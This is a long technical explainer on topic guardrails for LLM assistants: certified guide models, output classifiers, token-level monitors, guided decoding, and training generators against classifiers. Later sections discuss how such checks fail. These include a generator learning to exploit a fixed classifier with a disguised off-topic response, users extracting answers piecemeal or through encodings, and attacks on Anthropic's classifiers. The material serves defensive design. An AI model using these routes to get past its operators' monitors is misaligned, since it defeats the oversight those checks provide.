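**Gradient ascent** raises the probability of in-domain text and lowers that of off-topic text:

−E[log G(y⁺)] + E[log G(y⁻)]

**Negative preference optimization** also does both, but it compares off-topic probabilities with the reference:

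−E[log G(y⁺)] + (2/β) × E[log(1 + (G(y⁻)/R(y⁻))^β)]

**Direct preference optimization** uses pairs of responses and increases G's preference for the in-domain one, relative to the reference:

−E[log σ(β log(G(y⁺)/R(y⁺)) − β log(G(y⁻)/R(y⁻)))]

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the reference constrains the model.

**Binary classification** turns the model into an ordinary domain classifier, which gives the whole response one score.

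Training can always reduce the first objective further by making off-topic text less likely. In the second, the off-topic term approaches zero once G is far below R, so lowering G further barely reduces it. This probably explains much of the difference in how tight the limits became. Measured in powers of ten, the median improvement over L on the team's main test was about 15,000 with gradient ascent, 94 with negative preference optimization and 48 with direct preference optimization. VALID's original guide reached 155.

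Zhang and colleagues tested the guides on LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large collections of real chatbot conversations that they had not used in training. They also changed PubMedQA's correct answers to wrong ones and had a language model write convincing explanations for the wrong answers. The first three columns of results below are F1 scores. The last two are certified PubMedQA scores, compared with 72.5% for the unrestricted generator.

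| Guide | LMSYS | WildChat | False medical answers | PubMedQA at 10^-5 | PubMedQA at 10^-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID's original guide | 0.916 | 0.968 | 0.637 | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.719 | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.703 | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.717 | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| Binary classification | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.799 | 72.4% | 72.4% |

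The classifier did best on every test. It caught all 100 mathematics problems disguised as medical stories, such as dosage calculations, without rejecting any real medical answers. VALID's guide caught 86 of them, at a threshold that rejected 17% of the medical answers. Some operators would want a medical assistant to calculate doses, so these problems test one particular way of drawing the topic boundary.

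The false medical answers are still on topic, and the classifier may have responded to their style rather than their falsehood. A language model wrote the false explanations, whereas PubMedQA takes its written answers from research abstracts. About 70% of the classifier's off-topic training examples came from chatbots, so it could do well on such data by learning to treat chatbot prose as off-topic.

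Another of the team's results supports this explanation. The classifier rejected 0.1% of in-domain texts when tested on the benchmark's own answers, but 8.6% when the generator had written all the responses, both in-domain and off-topic. The rate for gradient ascent rose only from 1.6% to 3.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to a difference between the training and test responses, which is compatible with this explanation. An output check always judges text from a language model, so the 8.6% is more relevant to an operator than the 0.1%. The certified PubMedQA score of 72.4% may also be too optimistic, because it follows Emde and colleagues' set-up, which checks reference answers.

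### Why two papers disagree about VALID

Emde and colleagues report a certified PubMedQA score of 66.7% for VALID at 10^-5, while Zhang and colleagues report 31.8%. Both used Llama-3-8B as the generator, with nearly the same unrestricted score, and Zhang and colleagues tested the guide model that Emde and colleagues had released, so the difference must come mostly from how many answers the rule accepted. Dividing the certified scores by the unrestricted ones suggests that the rule accepted about 91% of the correctly answered questions in Emde and colleagues' paper and 44% in Zhang and colleagues'.

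The most likely cause is the choice of off-topic texts. To certify a system at 10^-5, researchers find the off-topic text with the highest limit and lower k until that limit is 10^-5, so a single text can set the threshold for the whole system. Emde and colleagues used only SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, with the medical categories removed. Zhang and colleagues also included conversations with ChatGPT and synthetic exchanges from a Llama model, and they acknowledge that some medical text may have remained in the synthetic exchanges after filtering. A single medical answer mislabelled as off-topic could require a much lower k, because VALID's guide would give it a high probability.

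This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Zhang and colleagues do not say which off-topic texts determined the thresholds for the benchmark. It is consistent with their test on LMSYS conversations, where VALID's guide had to reject more than half of the medical answers to reach any limit below 1.

A certificate of 10^-5 therefore means little unless the operator knows which texts it covers. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) criticises the copyright guarantee on similar grounds, because a company with more resources can find a more favourable safe model and claim a better figure. An operator comparing two guides should certify both on the same off-topic texts, preferably ones that neither developer chose.

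### Many unlikely responses can be likely together

The theorem limits the probability of each off-topic response separately, but the operator cares about their total.

With the figures from the worked example, a system can go off topic every time while the probability of each particular response stays well within the certified limit. Suppose that at each of 20 positions there are 25 off-topic words, each with a probability of 0.01 under G, and that some prompt leads L to choose among them at random, with a probability of 0.04 each. Every response is then off-topic, and each one passes because L's probability for each token is four times G's, a log ratio of 2 bits. The probability of any particular response is only 1.1 × 10^-28.

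This is a worst case, since real generators do not spread their probability so evenly. The high detection rates in the experiments suggest that most ordinary off-topic requests are far from this case. But those rates were measured on particular prompts, and the theorem was supposed to cover the prompts that were not tested.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits over F is impractical because F is too large and too hard to describe. But their example of how to choose ε doesn't account for the number of texts in the off-topic set. They imagine a system that handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and an operator who can tolerate one response from the set per year, so they recommend ε ≈ 10^-9. That would be right if the set contained one text. For a set of 1,000 texts, the certificate would allow up to about 315 such responses a year.

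The limit suits copyright better than keeping a model on topic, because a publisher worries about copies of a particular book, most of which would resemble one known text. Someone who doesn't want a shopping assistant to write poetry is worried about any poem it might write.

**Bounding the total.** Vyas and colleagues do get a limit on a whole set of responses, by adding up both sides of their inequality. The same step works for VALID if the operator replaces kN with a fixed allowance of K bits per response:

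P(off-topic response | x) ≤ 2^K × T × G(F)

Here G(F) is the probability that the guide writes off-topic text. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so an operator could estimate it once by sampling from the guide. But the multiplier is large. The in-domain response in the example needs an allowance of 20 bits, and with five attempts the multiplier is about 5 million. To keep the total below 1%, G(F) would have to be below about 2 × 10^-9. For a 100-token answer with the same ratio, the multiplier would exceed 10^30.

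Sampling cannot establish such small probabilities at a reasonable cost. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a standard statistical interval for this kind of question. If n samples contain no violation, the upper limit at 99% confidence is

1 − 0.005^(1/n) ≈ 5.3/n

A thousand samples with no off-topic output show only that the rate is below about 0.5%. Showing that G(F) is below 2 × 10^-9 would take nearly three billion samples, and a person or an automated judge would have to check each one.

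Nazeri and colleagues study a different guarantee, which covers all harmful responses together but only for one fixed prompt. Besides sampling, they search the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and add up the probabilities of those they find. The sum cannot exceed the true total, so it can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. *BEAVER (2025)* describes a method that calculates lower and upper limits on the probability that a response to a given prompt meets a requirement. The method classifies the prompt as safe or risky once one of the limits crosses a chosen threshold.

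| Method | Prompts covered | Responses covered |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | Every prompt | One response at a time |
| Nazeri and colleagues | One prompt | All harmful responses together |
| *BEAVER* | One prompt | All responses that break the requirement together |

An operator would like a guarantee for every prompt and all off-topic responses together. None of these methods provides one.

The limit also applies to each message separately, so off-topic output can add up over several messages. Cohen proves that a model can satisfy the copyright definition with an arbitrarily small k and still let a user recover its whole training set through many queries, because each answer can reveal a little. VALID has a similar weakness with short responses. In the worked example, the limit for a 20-token off-topic text is 5.5 × 10^-28, but the limit for a single off-topic token is 0.2. In the worst case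 the theorem allows, a user who asked for one word at a time and repeated each question until it worked could collect all 20 tokens in about 100 messages. Nobody has demonstrated this. An operator could prevent it by refusing to send very short responses, but that would also block legitimate answers such as "Yes".

PRISM's guides also read only the response, so like VALID they have trouble with answers such as "Once a year", whose topic depends on the prompt. Giving the guide the prompt would help, but G(y | x) would then replace G(y) in the limit, and a user could raise G(y | x) by choosing the right prompt. An operator can instead run VALID alongside a second classifier that reads both the request and the response. The limit still holds if both must accept, because the second check can't raise the probability of any response on a given attempt.

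### When the guide is a classifier

PRISM's best guide produces a score for the whole response and does not produce probabilities. Write s(y) for that score, and suppose it takes the place of log₂ G(y) in the rule. Acceptance then means that L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN + s(y)), and the same proof gives

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN + s(y))

The limit still holds for every prompt because the proof only requires G to be a number that does not depend on the prompt, whether or not it is a probability.

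But this makes a certificate easy to get with an ordinary veto by a classifier that reads only the response and always gives the same text the same verdict. If the classifier rejects a text, the system delivers that text with probability zero, whatever the prompt. If it rejects every text in an off-topic sample, the system has a domain certificate of ε = 0 on that sample. The certificate adds no information beyond the classifier's 0% miss rate on the sample.

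If the guide is a real language model, its probabilities add up to at most 1, so it cannot give a high probability to very many responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token responses, and in the worked example at most about 5 × 10^17 of them can have a limit above 10^-5. The theorem therefore sets a limit of 10^-5 or less on nearly all of them, including ones that nobody has tested. A classifier has no such constraint and could give a high score to every off-topic text outside the sample.

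A very small ε is also less impressive when it comes from a classifier's score. If further training widens the gap between the classifier's high and low scores, the limits on off-topic texts fall even if its classifications stay the same. This may be why PubMedQA accuracy with the classifier was 72.4% at both 10^-5 and 10^-10, while every other guide lost accuracy at the stricter level.

The classifier may still be the better choice. It caught more off-topic text than VALID's guide in nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' tests, and an operator can use it without calculating the generator's probabilities. The operator should base the choice on the classifier's measured miss and false rejection rates on responses from the actual generator, not on its ε.

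## Using the classifier during generation and in training

In a veto or a regeneration loop, the classifier evaluates finished responses. It can also act during generation, by stopping the response or changing the probabilities of possible next tokens. Before deployment, developers can train the generator to increase the classifier's score.

### Stopping a response midway

*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* presents TopicScope, a monitor that labels each token with one of seven topics, such as customer service, law or healthcare. A monitor like this could stop the earlier banking response where the pasta recipe begins.

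TopicScope works from a language model's hidden states rather than its text. Hidden states are lists of numbers that the model computes for each token and uses to predict the next one. TopicScope takes them from the last ten layers of Google's Gemma 3 and passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a small number of active features. Many of these features respond to one recognisable concept. A small detector then predicts each token's topic from its features and those of earlier tokens.

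For training data, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna write 10,000 requests with responses and label each passage by topic. About four in five covered several topics. A quarter of those changed topic without a connecting phrase, so a detector could not rely on cues such as "on a separate note". The researchers ran these finished texts through Gemma to train the detectors. The same detectors work on text that Gemma is still writing, because a token's hidden states depend only on the text up to that point and Gemma computes them the same way in both cases.

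Gemma responded to 1,000 requests, and detectors built with the better ways of selecting features assigned 90–98% of the tokens in its responses to a topic that the user had requested. With the worst way, one detector assigned only 69%. Nobody labelled the tokens in these responses, so the figures measure agreement with the request, and a detector that copied the request's topics would score 100%. Another test suggests that the detectors were not copying the request. When the researchers deleted a requested topic from a response but left it in the request, the detectors assigned that topic to only 1–4% of tokens on average.

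TopicScope has no off-topic class. When the researchers inserted jokes and small talk, the detectors had to assign them to one of the seven topics and mostly labeled them general news. An assistant allowed to discuss general news would therefore treat the jokes as permitted. Low confidence was sometimes a sign of inserted text. The probability that a detector was more confident about a real token than an inserted one ranged from 51%, almost chance, to 92%. The researchers suggest adding an off-topic class, but training it would require off-topic examples.

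TopicScope requires access to the model's hidden states, so operators can't use it with most rented models. Its detectors take little compute to run. The smallest have 1.4 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the larger Gemma model in the study.

### When to stop

A monitor that classifies every token has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 2% of in-domain tokens, independently of each other, a 500-token on-topic response will almost certainly contain a false flag. Requiring two flagged tokens in a row before stopping lowers the chance of a false stop to about 18%, and requiring five makes it negligible. Real errors tend to cluster, so false stops under these rules would be more common than these estimates. Requiring a longer run also lets more off-topic text reach the user before the stop.

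Most of the evidence on stopping rules comes from monitors for harmful text. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) use a monitor that estimates, at each token, the probability that the response so far is harmful. It stops the response if the probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two in a row. They rejected rules that need a long run of high scores, because those can never stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens.

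Lenin and colleagues also found a shortcut that a domain classifier could easily learn. In their first training set, 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so the monitor could do well by judging the request and ignoring the response. Given one safe and one harmful response to the same request, it handled only 13.9% of these pairs correctly. They trained it further on 106,043 new responses, in which about half of the harmful ones started out safe, and averaged the old and new models. Average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

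If a developer collects off-topic responses by turning the checks off, the data will be similarly unbalanced, because a generator that answers a request for Python usually starts writing code immediately. The training data should also include refusals of the same requests and responses that change subject halfway.

Monitors can also stop a response too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first harmful token in 300 responses, and two existing monitors tended to stop before it. The paper suggests that they were reacting to keywords. A topic monitor that does the same might cut off a bank's explanation of compound interest at the word "rabbits". *Predict, Don't React* (2026) treats early stopping as a goal and trains a monitor to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are. This monitor caught more harmful responses in time than a comparable one designed to detect where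 harm begins. Forecasting suits requests for code, since an opening like "Here is a function" makes the rest predictable, but it would do worse on an answer that goes off topic only for an example.

Stopping a response early can avoid generating a lot of text. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a response after each sentence. The monitor interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way through. The researchers had set its threshold for early interception, which probably means more false stops than an operator would accept. *SentGuard* (2026), which also checks after each sentence, avoided generating an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful response, depending on the benchmark.

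Stopping generation early makes an output check more useful to an operator who pays by the token. If a monitor stopped a 2,000-token Python program at 7%, the operator would pay for only 140 tokens.

### Text the user has already seen

An interface can delete text from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, therefore checks each chunk of text before releasing it and withholds the chunk that completes a forbidden pattern. His rules match word patterns, not meaning, but a domain classifier can also check text before it is released. If it checks one sentence at a time, the user waits for a sentence instead of the whole response.

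A verdict on partial text can change when more text arrives. Frost gives the example of a rule against the word "cat", which matches when a chunk ends in "cat" but stops matching if the next chunk begins with "s". The same can happen with whole sentences when a domain classifier checks them. "Python is a programming language" looks off-topic for a shopping assistant until the assistant adds that either laptop will run it.

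When the classifier signals a stop, the application can end the response, replace the rest with a safe completion, or let the response finish and send it for review. Lenin and colleagues leave this choice to the operator. When a response goes off topic, the part already shown is usually harmless and often useful, so the application can keep it and add a message such as "I can only help with banking questions." Review is enough for borderline additions that do little damage, such as a lunch suggestion.

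The system can also regenerate the rest of the response from the last accepted sentence. This works poorly if that sentence introduces a recipe, because the generator will tend to go on and write it. As with rejected drafts, the system should leave the withheld text out of the conversation history, or the generator may continue from it in the next turn.

### Reweighting the next token

A classifier can also make off-topic text less likely in the first place. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token on the condition that the complete response will be in-domain:

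p(token | text, in-domain) ∝ p(token | text) × p(in-domain | text, token)

The generator supplies the first factor, and the classifier supplies the second. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the system divides the products by their sum to get probabilities. The table applies this calculation to the earlier request for a Python function, using invented classifier estimates.

| Opening word | Generator's probability | Chance that the response will be in-domain | Product | New probability |
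|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.588 | 0.972 |
| "Sure" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| "Here" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The chance of opening with "Sure" or "Here" falls from 40% to about 3%. The system repeats the calculation for every token.

The classifier's factor is hard to estimate because the word "Sure" isn't off-topic in itself. Its value depends on what would follow:

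p(in-domain | text, token) = Σ p(continuation | text, token) × p(in-domain | complete response)

The sum covers every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025, *TRACE Back from the Future*). Methods differ mainly in how they approximate this sum.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict the label of a complete text from its beginning. To save time, the system considers only the generator's 200 most likely tokens at each step.

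Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on seven topics, each defined by a list of words. Human raters judged 78% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 16% of those from the unguided generator, GPT-2 Medium. FUDGE could also lead up to a topic word. When the topic was space, it generated text about "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth, although "ship" was not on the list. A cruder method that gave every listed word a fixed bonus often repeated the list, and raters scored its fluency at 2.50 out of 5. Yang and Klein say that FUDGE can't guarantee the desired result either, because its classifier only approximates the sum.

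**GeDi.** An ordinary classifier has to read the text once for every candidate token, and a vocabulary can contain tens of thousands. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this with a small language model that can write in two modes, one for the desired kind of text and one for the undesired kind. If both kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(in-domain | text) = P_in(text) / [P_in(text) + P_off(text)]

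where P_in and P_off are the probabilities of the text in each mode. A language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary at once, so two runs per step cover every candidate. Guided generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 unguided and 3.1 for PPLM, an older method that adjusts the generator's hidden states.

GeDi also raises the classifier's factor to a power ω greater than 1, which strengthens the guidance. With ω = 2, the chance of "Sure" or "Here" in the example falls to about 0.1%. Bayes' rule corresponds to ω = 1, and a higher power magnifies the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct judgements.

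### Guided decoding since 2023

Several newer methods need no trained classifier. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, run the same generator with and without an instruction and use the ratio between the two probabilities as the classifier's factor:

p(token | text, instruction)^γ / p(token | text)^(γ − 1)

Suppose a system prompt raises the probability that the generator answers a Python request with "Sorry" from 0.1 to 0.6. With γ = 2, the method raises it further to about 0.95. The method roughly doubles the computation, and it can only amplify an effect that the system prompt already has. If the system prompt doesn't change the generator's probabilities, neither does the method.

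*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) replaces the classifier with word statistics from labelled texts. This controlled readability, politeness and toxicity better than prompting alone, but the paper did not test topics. *ILRR* (2026) uses five reference texts per topic to steer diffusion language models, which write by gradually filling in a whole passage, towards space, religion or science. It used GPT-4o-mini to judge the results because such open-ended topics have no ready-made classifiers.

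Weng and colleagues calculate the sum over continuations exactly by simplifying both the predictions of future text and the classifier. They replace the generator's predictions with those of a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of language model, and use a classifier that multiplies together one weight per word. In their main test, which was avoiding toxic text with GPT-2 Large, they drew 25 continuations of each prompt. The chance of getting at least one toxic continuation fell from 25.4% to 2.6%, compared with 21.7% for GeDi and 37.1% for FUDGE. The method added about 10% to generation time, and training a classifier for a new attribute took seconds.

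One weight per word may be adequate for toxicity, but it is a crude way to separate topics. The word "Python" would count equally against a response that contains a program and one that recommends a laptop for a Python course.

*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) compared older methods on the same prompts. GeDi's texts matched the requested topic 84.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% for Llama 2 70B when it was simply asked for the topic. This gap probably exaggerates what GeDi would add today, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the instructions were minimal. The three classifiers that judged the texts were also trained on AG News, a collection of news articles that GeDi's developers had used in their own topic tests.

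These topic tests start from a neutral opening and push the text towards a subject, but an assistant also has to handle requests about other subjects. If a user asks a shopping assistant for Python code, pushing the reply towards shopping could produce an irrelevant advertisement for laptops, when a short refusal would be better. The classifier has to count refusals as in-domain, as in the table, or the guidance will suppress them too.

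### The classifier as a training reward

Guided decoding adds computation to every response. Developers can instead train the generator to write text that the classifier scores highly. They sample responses to many requests, score them, and adjust the generator's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. On its own, this training would maximize the score by making the generator give the single highest-scoring response every time, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

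Let π0(y) be the original model's probability of response y to some request, π(y) the trained model's probability, and D(y) the classifier's score between 0 and 1. Training maximises

Σ π(y) log D(y) − β × Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π0(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

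To find the best π, combine the two sums:

−β × Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π0(y) × D(y)^(1/β))]

Let Z be the sum of π0(y) × D(y)^(1/β) over all responses, and let q(y) = π0(y) × D(y)^(1/β) / Z, so that the values of q add up to 1. The expression becomes

β log Z − β × Σ π(y) log [π(y) / q(y)]

Training can't change the first term. The remaining sum is another divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when π = q. The optimum is therefore

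π(y) = π0(y) × D(y)^(1/β) / Z

Suppose a shopper asks which laptop to buy for a programming course, and the generator has three possible responses.

| Response | Original probability | Score | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends two laptops | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.780 | 0.866 |
| Compares x86 and ARM chips | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.134 |
| Writes a Python program | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

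At β = 1, the products are 0.54, 0.15 and 0.002, and dividing each by their sum, 0.692, gives the probabilities. At β = 0.5, the formula squares the scores, which shrinks low scores by a larger factor. If D(y) is the true probability that response y is in-domain, the optimum at β = 1 is what Bayes' rule gives. Sanchez and colleagues start from a formula of the same form, with γ in place of 1/β.

A yes-or-no classifier gives every response a score of 1 or 0, and raising these to a power changes nothing, so the penalty's strength makes no difference. Rejected responses get a probability of 0 and the others keep their relative probabilities, exactly as in the regeneration loop without an attempt cap. With a threshold of 0.5, the three responses would have probabilities of 0.667, 0.333 and 0.

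The operator can reproduce the β = 1 column exactly without training if the loop accepts each response with a probability equal to its score. This takes about 1.4 draws per accepted response on average. Training mainly replaces the extra draws with computation done once beforehand, and it only approximates the optimum.

The reward in the formula is the logarithm of the score. If developers use the score itself, the optimum becomes proportional to π0(y) × exp(D(y)/β), and the Python program still has a probability of 4.9% at β = 1. Scores of 0.02 and 0.9 differ by only 0.88, so the reward for avoiding the program is small.

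Training depends only on how the responses to a request score relative to one another. If every response scores 0.02, the optimum for that request is the original model, and the user gets an off-topic answer as often as before. Training can help only when the generator already has some chance of refusing and the classifier scores the refusal higher than the off-topic answers. If the classifier scores "I can only help with shopping questions" lower than a Python program surrounded by talk of laptops, training will make the generator refuse less often.

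### How this differs from a generative adversarial network

A generator trained against a classifier resembles one in a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the design that Fence borrowed to invent training queries. In a GAN, the generator and the discriminator take turns to improve. The discriminator tries to maximise this quantity and the generator tries to minimise it:

average of log D(real example) + average of log(1 − D(generated example))

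For any generator, the best discriminator assigns a text the score p_real / (p_real + p_gen), where p_real is the text's probability in the real data and p_gen is its probability under the generator. A text that the generator produces twice as often as it appears in the real data gets 1/3. Once the generator matches the real data, every text gets 1/2, and the scores no longer provide a signal for training the generator.

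| | GAN discriminator | Domain classifier used as a reward |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Whether a text is real or generated | Whether a text is in-domain |
| While the generator trains | Keeps learning | Usually stays fixed |
| Scores if training succeeds | 1/2 for every text | High for everything the generator writes |

A GAN discriminator trained on general text would accept a Python program written by a person and reject a clumsy but relevant answer about returning a jacket, whereas a domain classifier should reject the program and accept the answer.

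The fixed classifier also can't learn from texts that fool it, whereas a GAN's discriminator trains on such texts and can learn to reject them. The fixed classifier therefore keeps rewarding the same mistake, and its signal doesn't fade the way a GAN's does. Only the penalty, or a developer who ends the training, limits how far the generator exploits the mistake.

### Optimising against a fixed classifier

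A small error in the classifier can dominate the result if the penalty is weak. Suppose the generator has a fourth possible response to the shopper, a Python program disguised as a laptop recommendation. It is off-topic, but the classifier gives it 0.99. Its original probability is only 0.001, which the example takes from the honest recommendation. The formula then gives these results:

| β | Average classifier score | Off-topic responses |
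|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 | 10.1% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.91 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 96% |

The off-topic share falls at first because the optimum nearly eliminates the plain Python program, then rises as the disguised program becomes more common. The average score improves with each row of the table, so a developer who looked only at the score would choose the worst model.

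Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used an automatic toxicity scorer to make a language model less toxic. After strong interventions, human raters found that many of the texts that still had high toxicity scores were harmless, so the scorer was no longer a good guide to further progress. The interventions also made the model worse at handling text about minority groups and text in their dialects.

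Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely. They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a generator against a smaller model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original generator, the large model's score for best-of-N selection followed a curve of the form

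d × (u − v × d)

where u and v are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = u / (2v), and beyond that point more optimisation does harm. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a divergence penalty worked much like stopping early and did not measurably improve the large model's score at a given distance.

Guidance can raise a classifier's score without producing the intended result. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) used classifiers to guide a diffusion language model towards text in a required format, which a program can check exactly. With the best classifier, guidance raised the average score from 0.4 to 0.6 but did not significantly increase the share of correct outputs. On tests that required JSON, a common data format, no outputs were correct. The classifiers had ROC-AUCs between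 0.74 and 0.81, compared with 0.99 for the fine-tuned encoders for off-topic requests, so guidance towards a topic might work better.

Training can also make responses more alike. In toxicity tests by Weng and colleagues, three methods that retrained GPT-2 Large sharply reduced toxicity but produced less varied text. For one of these methods, direct preference optimization, the entropy of the continuations (a measure of how unpredictable they are) was 39.5, compared with 52.1 for the original model and 52.5 for Weng and colleagues' own guided decoding. An assistant whose answers all follow the same high-scoring pattern may look safe in a topic test but be less useful to customers.

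### Limiting the damage

To decide when to stop training, developers should use a judge that took no part in it, preferably people who label a sample of responses. Lorandi and Belz found that the choice of automatic judge can change which method looks best. PPLM came first with 81.9% under one of their topic classifiers, slightly ahead of GeDi, but under another PPLM scored 65.9% and GeDi 85.4%. They recommend averaging the scores of several judges. Averaging helps most when the judges were trained on different data.

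Developers can also retrain the classifier as the generator changes. They sample new responses from it, have people label the ones the classifier scores highest, and add the off-topic ones to the classifier's training data. The classifier can then partly catch up with the generator, as a GAN discriminator does, but people still decide what counts as on topic. Lenin and colleagues did something similar when they built their second training set around their first monitor's errors.

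The output check should then use a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward. At β = 0.02 in the example, 16% of responses are off-topic, and nearly all of them score 0.99, so the same classifier would accept them at any reasonable threshold.

For many operators, it is safer not to train against the classifier. If they instead veto outputs that score below a threshold and redraw, a disguised program's unusually high score raises its probability no more than a passing score would. In the example, with a threshold of 0.5, that probability rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

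## Users who try to obtain off-topic answers

A generator trained against a fixed classifier can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Users can search for the same mistakes by trying one request after another, and they can share what they find.

### What the user can see

Pal and colleagues designed Uber's guardrail for a user who reaches the assistant only through its public interface. This user can send any number of requests, sees every response and knows roughly what the assistant is for, but can't see its system prompt or internal workings. With a topic check, those workings include the classifier's scores and any rejected drafts.

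Emde and colleagues count an attack as successful if it produces a coherent response outside the permitted subject. The motives they list include using the assistant as a cheap tool and embarrassing the company. The first requires correct answers, and often, while the second requires only a screenshot of one answer, even a wrong one.

An operator can limit what a user learns from a failed attempt by sending the same fixed refusal whichever check rejects it. The user may still be able to tell which check it was from the response time, because an input check rejects a request before the generator has written anything.

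### What has to go wrong

The user gets an off-topic answer only if the generator complies and the classifier accepts the result. With both an input check and an output check, the probability is

P(success) = P(input check accepts) × P(generator complies | request accepted) × P(output check accepts | off-topic response)

Suppose a disguised request passes the input check 20% of the time, the generator then complies half the time, and the output check misses 10% of the resulting responses. The user's chance of getting an off-topic answer is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%.

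An operator can't take these three figures from tests on ordinary traffic, because each one depends on how the user words the request.

Disguising a request to get it past the classifier can also make the answer worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how two attacks affected the answers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, the model scored 74.2% without an attack, 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. A Python function of that quality would be of little use to someone who wants free coding help, but it would be enough for someone who only wants a screenshot of an off-topic answer. The difference between the two attacks concerns the researchers because it suggests that people could find others that degrade the answers less.

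### Why responses are harder to disguise than requests

The user writes the request and can include text that may mislead an input check. The generator writes the response, which must contain off-topic content to be useful to that user, so an output check examines what the operator wants to stop. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's system, credits the output classifier with countering many common attacks. The input classifier's role includes blocking attempts to get around the output classifier.

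This argument assumes that the user doesn't control the response, which is only partly true. A user can ask for a particular style, format or vocabulary, and the generator will often use it. The argument also assumes that the classifier can recognise any response that is useful to the user. Cunningham and colleagues found exceptions, in which the response looked harmless unless the reader also knew the request. Their earlier output classifier read only the response, so it lacked this context.

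They replaced the two separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which first reads the request alone and then judges the response in light of it. This makes a disguised response easier to recognise, but it also exposes the classifier to the user's wording. Emde and colleagues avoid that exposure by not showing the request to their guide model.

### How classifiers fail

Some responses are in a form that the classifier can't read, such as an encoding or a private vocabulary. A topic classifier can block these by accepting only text it recognises as on topic, whereas a harm classifier may let them through because it has to recognise harmful content to block it. An operator loses this advantage by choosing the looser boundary that lets harmless gibberish through, because encoded text can look like gibberish.

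A classifier trained only on English prose cannot reliably score a table, a block of markup or a reply in Welsh, and could give it a high score by accident. If the operator serves only English speakers, a language check before the classifier solves part of this problem. Otherwise, the training data needs in-domain and off-topic examples in every language and format the assistant can produce.

A classifier that gives the whole response one score can also miss off-topic content mixed into in-domain text. Uber's guardrail blocked most mixed messages in its test, but a program had combined the two parts of each message in a regular way. A user who keeps rewriting the mixture may get past the guardrail more often.

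A conversation can also drift off topic over many turns. If the classifier judges each message by how well it follows from the last one, every step can look reasonable while the conversation moves from laptops to programming to a finished program. Comparing every response with the original topic boundary keeps the standard fixed. However, a user can still collect an off-topic answer in small pieces that could each belong to a conversation about laptops, and detecting this requires checking the whole conversation.

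### How attempts add up

If each request succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n requests is

1 − (1 − s)^n

At 1% per request, 200 requests succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

| Success per request | 10 requests | 200 requests | 1,000 requests | Requests for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 87% | over 99.9% | 69 |
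| 0.1% | 1.0% | 18% | 63% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 6,931 |

Here s covers everything that happens after one request, including any redraws in the regeneration loop.

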